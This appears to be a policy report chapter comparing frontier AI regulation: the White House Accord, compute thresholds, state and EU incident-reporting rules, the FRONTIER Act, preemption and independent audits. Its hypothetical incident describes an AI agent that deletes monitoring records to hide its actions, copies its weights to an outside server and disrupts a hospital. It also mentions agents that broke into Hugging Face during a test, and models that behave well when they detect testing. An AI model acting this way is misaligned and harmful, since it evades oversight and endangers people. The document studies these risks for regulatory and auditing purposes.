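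AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, notes that the Accord's 308 words use "should" throughout and name no auditors. It adds that every signatory already had safety teams, external evaluations and some board oversight. That same month, the signatories had also publicly demanded more than they promised in the Accord. Amodei, for instance, had asked in his essay for evaluators to have the same access as an employee.

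The signatories agreed on some deadlines when they met officials on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. AI Central had also complained that the Accord had none. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

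These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 White House commitments, which companies kept very unevenly and nobody monitored. By February, journalists will be able to ask each signatory who its auditor is. It will be harder for them to judge the quality of the audit, because the Accord sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test.

Rost compared six ways of governing AI and considers the voluntary commitments of frontier companies the weakest institutional design, though also the one that actually operates for the most capable models. His test of accountability is whether somebody can see what a company did, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. The Accord gives all three tasks to people the company hires or to its directors. A determined board committee could do them well, but directors also answer to shareholders who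 may want the model released.

As a remedy for competition, the Accord has a more basic gap than its lack of fines, because none of its four layers requires a company to share its auditor's findings with anyone but its own board. A rival that needed to be two-thirds sure that the company was being cautious would learn little from the Accord. None of the layers requires a company to slow down, either, so a developer could monitor every model thoroughly, satisfy its auditor and still go as fast as it liked.

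The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify" these measures into law over time. AI Central sees this as a way for big companies to write rules they already meet and smaller competitors would struggle to afford. The government is still studying the question. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the period runs from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

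## Which frontier developers are covered and what they must disclose

The White House Accord lets each company decide how much outsiders learn about its models. Three years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had asked governments to demand more and proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier models: standards, visibility and compliance. Officials would write safety standards with companies, researchers and other groups, and revise them quickly as the technology changed. Registration, regular reports and whistleblower protection would let regulators see what was happening inside companies. To make developers comply, a government could set up an authority to punish breaches, or require a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one.

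The paper also proposed some minimum standards. Developers would test a model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and repeat the assessment if they later learned something important.

Legislators have mostly focused on disclosure and have done less to set standards. California, New York and the EU all require developers to report serious incidents and describe how they manage severe risks. The EU has a detailed code of practice, while California lets each large developer write its own safety plan and then requires the company to follow it. All three enforce their rules with fines, and none requires a licence to train or release a model.

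### The model, the company or the use

A legislature must decide who has to write reports before it can require them. It can regulate particular uses of AI, models with certain properties, or certain kinds of companies.

The EU's high-risk duties apply to particular uses of AI, such as an employer using it to choose between job applicants. Use-based rules leave developers free to experiment, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such rules can still hold back development because the cost of complying deters customers. The rules also apply too late to address some frontier risks. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them.

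Model-based rules usually apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based rules, which apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as spending more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change quickly. Entity-based rules can also address risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

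### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Predicting the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations.

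Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. This is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a quarter of California's threshold of 10^26. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California's frontier law does not apply to it.

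Training a larger model, with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds. In California, the developer's duties depend on its revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer with $400 million must report incidents and publish some information about the model. One with $600 million must also publish a safety framework, because revenue above $500 million makes it a "large" developer. The EU's duties for such models do not depend on revenue, so they apply even to a developer with no sales.

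Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. If the larger model used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and California's law would not cover it.

### What compute misses

In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. That month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that such a model does better when it has more time to think. This extra computation happens when somebody asks a question, so a threshold for training compute does not count it. OpenAI also made a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

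Training compute is also hard to count. A legislature has to decide how to treat the compute developers use to generate training data with other AI models, training runs that crash and restart, and experiments that add nothing to the finished model. If two states decide differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one but not in the other. A company might also arrange its training to stay just under the threshold.

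Compute thresholds can cover too many models as well as too few. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold each year, including some whose models are far behind the frontier. The sponsors of SB 1047 tried to limit this by covering only models that cost at least $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models above 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The number was a rough way to pick out the next generation of models.

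Entity-based rules have gaps too, and revenue is a particularly poor test. A start-up that has spent $3 billion on one powerful model may have nothing on sale and therefore no revenue. It would not qualify as a large developer under California's revenue test, though it would under a rule based on spending. Neither test would cover a small group that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to design viruses.

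California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed thresholds for both compute and revenue. This spares small firms and universities, but it will also exclude a cheap, dangerous model, even if regulators know about it.

### The laws side by side

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a guide for people who work at AI companies to the Californian and European rules. New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and much faster incident reports.

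| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Much as in California | Providers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, unless the AI Office exempts them |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one | Large developers publish a more detailed one | Companies that sign the code of practice send one to the AI Office |
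| Report on each new model | Published by the time of release | Much as in California | Sent to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Special protection for risk staff | Left to the state's general employment law | EU whistleblower directive, plus promises in the code |
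| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Illinois has passed a closely related law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is separate from the code on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties. The code is much more specific about testing than California's law. It recommends, for example, that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release.

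California and the EU both want developers to manage the risks of biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European code adds harmful manipulation, which makes it the only one of these frontier rules to deal directly with how AI-generated content affects its readers. California's list also includes AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own.

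SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This partly addresses a complaint by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers that companies neglect such risks. But the summary covers only what the company has assessed, so a careless company may have little to report.

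Penalties differ far more than deadlines do. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum is $600 million, or 3%. In the game between two developers, a penalty changed their behaviour only if it exceeded the gain from going fast. A company that would earn more than $1 million by launching a day earlier might well accept California's fine, although it would also have to consider the publicity.

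### Who may speak up

Several of these rules depend on employees, because a regulator cannot easily notice an incident that a company has kept quiet. SB 53 protects staff in California who assess or manage risks. According to Kodama and Chen, an employer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about its activities if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company and tell them every month what has happened to their report.

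Other employees in California are protected only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken a law. An engineer on a product team who sees a dangerous but lawful experiment therefore has less protection than a colleague on the safety team who sees the same thing. The distinction is odd because the shuttle's history suggests that anyone who works near a fault can be the first to warn of it.

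In the EU, companies that sign the code agree not to retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection under the EU's whistleblower directive. The AI Office has an online form for their reports.

### One incident under each rule

A hypothetical incident shows how the deadlines work. A large Californian developer, which also offers its model in New York and the EU, uses an AI agent for its own engineering work. At nine o'clock on Monday 1 March 2027, staff discover that the agent has been deleting monitoring records to hide its actions. Nobody had set this up as a test, and the behaviour points to a much greater risk of catastrophe.

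California counts such deception as a critical safety incident, so the company must report it by 16 March. If New York also does, the company should report it to the state by nine o'clock on Thursday 4 March. The European code sets no specific deadline for deception that has harmed nobody, so the company might reasonably wait before reporting it to the AI Office.

On Wednesday 3 March the staff find that the agent has copied the model's weights to a rented server. The EU allows five days to report a serious security breach of this kind, so a report is due on Monday 8 March. In California, access to the weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, so this discovery creates no new deadline there.

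On Sunday 7 March, the copied model gets into a hospital's computers, and nurses can no longer see what doses their patients need. Because people are in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate Californian authority, such as the police. The EU gives it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and, if a patient dies, ten days to report the death. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report analysing the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

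The deleted records were a near miss and the best chance to prevent what followed. Only New York's rule would have alerted a regulator to them before the hospital lost its data. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen more than a week after the attack, and the European code lists mostly harms that have already happened. A fast deadline is therefore more useful for near misses than for disasters, which the police and the press will usually hear about anyway. But it helps only if someone at the agency reads the report promptly and knows how to respond.

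### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress has been considering a federal version of these duties since 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its frontier duties applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft copied California's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It also covered research, fraud, schools and jobs, so up to eight House committees would have had to consider it.

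The sponsors therefore split it up. By September, eleven bills that together contained most of it had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Companies in every tier have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Financial amounts are counted over the previous three years.

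| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main disclosure duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a public framework, an annual audit, registration and regular reports on internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

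The bill is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal than the state laws are, because it includes a spending test as well as a revenue test. But a company must meet both, so the start-up that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would still fall outside the large tier. Anthropic's draft bill would cover a company that met either a revenue test or a spending test.

A developer would have to publish its report on a new model by the time the model is released. The report would describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how much outsiders were involved. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it would have to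 explain why and give the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have required Anthropic and other companies that loosened their pledges to explain those changes publicly, though the bill does not require the reasons to be good.

The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than in the June draft. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if lives were at risk. Theft of the weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. In the hospital example, the company would have had to report the deleted records by Thursday and the copied weights by Saturday, a day before the attack. Members of the public could also report incidents. The fine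 would be up to $1 million a day while a violation continues, so a company that withheld a report for 100 days could owe $100 million.

The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. If someone found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the compute, only Congress could extend the law to it. The July bill also lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

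### The dispute over preemption

Most opposition to both versions concerned preemption, meaning a federal law overriding state laws. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that this could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office also listed California's rule on publishing summaries of training data, and parts of its law on marking AI-generated content, among the laws at risk. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

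The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, rejected the clause, and the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that the industry would use it in court "to strike down state measures", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

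The July bill preempts less state law. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate the companies that use AI, and enforce general laws. But the July clause has no expiry date. The June freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

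California could argue that SB 53 is not "new", since it would predate the federal law. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to cover SB 53. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas.

A more serious problem is that the bill, as written, could end California's duty to have a framework up to a year before the federal duty begins. The July text does not delay preemption, but it gives large developers a year after the law is passed to publish their frameworks.

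On 19 November Trahan published an outline of her rewrite, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. Lau and colleagues cite *Politico*'s report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, the development that worries Amodei most. By the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

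### One national rule or a floor

Supporters of a single national rule say that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different ones. Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the June draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be.

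The trade group also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Very few of those laws concern frontier models, so the FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all of them in place, which weakens the count as an argument for one rule. The frontier laws resemble one another and apply mainly to a handful of companies that can afford lawyers in several states. Differences in how states count training compute are a better argument for uniformity, because they could leave a developer unsure whether a law applies to it. Congress could settle that with a common definition and still let states add duties.

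Supporters of state laws reply that states have passed frontier laws and Congress has not. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a backstop for holding technology companies to account while Congress stalled. States can also try different rules, and the hospital example suggests this is useful, since New York's deadline worked better than California's. If Congress had fixed a national 15-day deadline in June, as the first draft proposed, New York could not have set a shorter one. A federal agency could update some rules, and the July bill requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. But an administration that disliked regulation could leave those requirements weak.

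The White House has already tried to restrain the states without an act of Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in February 2026 his administration wrote to Utah's Senate to oppose a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could eliminate them, which is why the wording of the FRONTIER Act matters so much to both sides.

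A federal floor would keep the stricter state rules, but somebody would have to decide which rules are stricter. Suppose a state gives companies 15 days to report an incident, longer than the federal law allows, but also requires them to report near misses, which the federal law leaves out. A company could argue that the longer deadline makes the state law weaker, and the state could argue that the broader scope makes it stricter. Congress could avoid much of the resulting litigation by requiring each duty to be compared separately. The company would then follow the shorter deadline for incidents that both laws cover and the state's deadline for near misses.

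Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes opportunities for bipartisan bills but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

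## Independent audits and company safety plans with legal force

The state frontier laws all require large developers to follow safety plans that they write themselves. Legal scholars call this management-based regulation, because the law governs how a company manages a risk but lets the company choose the measures. A legislature could instead require a specific measure, such as storing model weights on computers without an internet connection, or a specific result, such as a model answering no more than a set share of requests about nerve agents.

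In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ too much for one rule to fit them all and where regulators cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Some of the best evidence that such laws can work comes from factories. In 2007 Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, including some in 14 states that required plans for reducing the use or release of toxic chemicals. Plants that had to plan cut their releases more than others did, though the effect seemed to fade after about six years. But the plants also had to report publicly how many pounds of each chemical they released, so anyone could see whether a plan had failed, whereas no comparable figure exists for the risk that an AI model will help someone start an epidemic.

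The design also does little about weak plans that companies follow. If xAI's promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time had been legally binding, releasing its coding model could have led to a fine. A competitor that had promised only to consider its test results carefully could have released the same model without breaking its plan. Giving plans legal force could therefore lead companies to write vaguer ones.

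### How an audit differs from a test

An audit can show whether a company follows its safety plan, and a good audit would also judge the plan itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as a rigorous check in which outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors need secure access to the company's unpublished information to do both.

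A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures some property of a model, such as how many questions about growing viruses it answers correctly. In a red-team test, people attack the model, for example by rewording a forbidden request until the filter misses it. An auditor may use both methods, but also has to answer questions that no test of a model can settle, such as whether the company ran the tests its plan promised and whether it ran them on the version it released. If a result was bad, the auditor also has to find out who decided to go ahead and whether that person had seen the result.

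### What an auditor needs

An auditor with too little access can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A developer may show the auditor its safest public model while its staff use a riskier one. It may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. It may also secure its public service but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards. An audit of OpenAI's public chatbot in June 2026 would have revealed little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because those agents were part of an internal test.

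Giving auditors more access increases the risk of leaks, so the paper suggests that they use monitored computers or work on the company's premises. It also suggests that they run their tests where the company cannot watch and prepare for the questions.

Auditors must also know enough to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved unusually well. Barkett and colleagues point out that people gain this expertise by building frontier models, so it accumulates inside the companies. An auditing firm can hire former employees, but they should not have to judge work that they or their friends did recently.

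Auditors' fees can make them less independent even if the fees do not depend on the result, because a client they criticise may not hire them again. Evaluators who charge nothing still need the company to give them access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI had provided free.

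Auditors need a standard that the developer did not write, because otherwise a developer with a vague plan will get a clean report. They also need to report problems to someone who can act on them, such as a board that can delay a release or a regulator that can fine the company. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's directors and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or a redacted version.

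### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they may still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with its filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
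| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions; staff from several teams | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also the hardware, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

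At AAL-1, the auditors mostly have to believe what the company tells them. After three weeks, they might conclude that they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and check whether it had followed its rules before a release. Only the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, and neither was technically feasible in January 2026. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if companies and others invested heavily.

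Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Cost is a weak objection for large developers. A $1 million audit equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the threshold at which the state laws treat a developer as large.

The paper's other recommendations mostly concern the auditors. It proposes an accreditation scheme, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It also recommends that governments require audits of AI systems they buy, and that insurers be clear about which AI risks they cover. Several authors work for organisations that could expect more work if audits became compulsory,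 including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This is a reason to be careful with their estimate of demand, though they are also among the few people who have done such work.

### Illinois requires audits and California certifies auditors

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Mondaq, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This excludes an auditor who owns shares in the company, but presumably not one who charges it a fee. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report and give state officials a copy if they ask for one.

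Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have developed such standards over decades, but standards for frontier AI are still at an early stage, so a quick audit at AAL-1 might satisfy the law. An annual audit may also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want continuous monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

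California has begun by setting rules for AI auditors rather than requiring audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In September 2026 the state passed two laws on auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary certificate for "independent verification organisations" that can show expertise in AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws.

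GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a certified organisation to accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The organisation must report its methods and relevant changes in its funding to the state each year, but it need not hand over its findings about each company. AB 1405 bars anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit from working on that audit for 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

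SB 813 gives companies a reason to pay for a voluntary audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive. This protection might lead a company to hire a thorough auditor, or to look for a lenient one. California does require independent audits for companion chatbots that children use, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, but not for a frontier model that could help design a virus.

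Neither Californian scheme is running yet. An executive order in September brought the deadlines forward, so the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

In November a panel of experts recommended that California go much further by setting its own minimum standards for developers, making independent assessment compulsory, licensing the assessors and considering assigning them to companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the assessors would give regulators their unredacted findings. These changes would deal with weak plans, lenient auditors and secret results, but the legislature would have to pass them, and it does not return until 7 December.

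The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so the licensed bodies that would assess very large developers under it do not exist yet. If developers could hire and dismiss these bodies, a federal licence would show that a body was competent but would not remove the pressure to please its client.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved faster than the legislatures. After Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture were already running a joint business group, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.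 Accenture might struggle to qualify as Anthropic's auditor under the Illinois rule.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in mid-October, is much stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators get less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, does limited reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

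OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' safeguards and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect attempts to do so. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

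In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because they receive only the access each assessment needs. This limit matters most for problems that nobody thought to include in the assessment. A METR researcher at Anthropic might hear about such a problem over lunch, but an evaluator with a fixed list of files probably wouldn't.

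| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses | Who sees the findings | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | The public gets a summary; officials can request the report | First audits due in 2028 |
| California (SB 813) | The company may pay | The company, if it wants an audit | The company; the state receives the auditor's methods | No organisation certified yet |
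| METR at Anthropic | METR, if Anthropic's October plan for non-profits applies | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | The public, with narrow redactions | Access granted in October |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not settled publicly in October | OpenAI, with Apollo's agreement | The public, with wider limits | Agreement signed in November |

The public could learn more from the voluntary schemes than from the laws, and sooner. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangements, and other developers need not invite evaluators at all. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits of every large developer its law covers.

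### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long relied on companies to do part of the checking, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly this can fail. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false sensor readings caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it.

Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design to compete quickly with a new Airbus, and it added MCAS to offset their effect on handling. It wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve the aircraft as a version of the existing 737, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator training. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft but let it depend on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues note that Boeing assessed each change and found it acceptable.

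The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis and certification work on its behalf. These employees had the expertise and access that outside auditors often lack, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about when MCAS could operate. A congressional investigation also found that when some of the FAA's own engineers raised concerns about the certification, their managers overruled them. A more independent inspector would therefore not have been enough unless someone at the agency was willing to act.

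Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it, because the FAA would have needed far more engineers to do all the work itself. The FAA must now approve the individual Boeing employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. They must also run a formal safety management system, a requirement that is management-based regulation. Congress also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

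Safety problems at Boeing have continued despite these reforms. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The following month, an expert review ordered by Congress found that Boeing's managers and staff still viewed its safety culture differently, and that employees who acted for the FAA could still face retaliation.

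An outside auditor is in a better position than Boeing's employees were, because the AI company does not decide the auditor's promotions. But an auditor that gets most of its income from one client is not much better off. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators whose funding does not come from the developer and who can investigate without its permission. They compare such evaluators to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. However, the board mostly acts after a crash, while an AI auditor would have to find faults before an accident.

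### Caution or paperwork

Legal duties can help cautious people inside a company. A tester who wants two more weeks can say that the plan requires another test and that skipping it would be illegal, which is harder for a manager to dismiss than a personal worry. Audits could also help careful companies compete. Brundage and colleagues argue that a reckless developer can currently make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, because customers cannot tell the difference. In a stag hunt, a published audit would also give rivals a reason to believe the company was being careful.

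But people can comply with a duty without thinking about danger. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair studied Australian mining companies and argued in 2009 that management-based rules could become an empty ritual at mines where staff distrusted the management. Barkett and colleagues likewise doubt that more rules alone would stop AI companies from drifting. Their recommendations include a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine, before a release, that it has gone badly wrong and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. A company could turn this into another form to fill in, but staff would struggle to do it honestly without looking for new dangers.

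Auditors can also check whether safety reviews affect a developer's decisions. If a developer's records contain forty safety reviews and none of them delayed or changed a release, its models may have been very safe, or the reviews may have been a formality. To find out, an auditor could pick the five worst test results of the year and ask the people who found them what happened next.

Those people must feel able to answer. Illinois protects contractors as well as employees who report safety concerns, and AB 1405 protects whistleblowers at the auditing firms, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed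 this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, but the dispute points to a gap in the law. California's special protection for risk staff does not cover what they tell an outside evaluator, even one the company invited.

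## Licences, emergency orders, bans and liability

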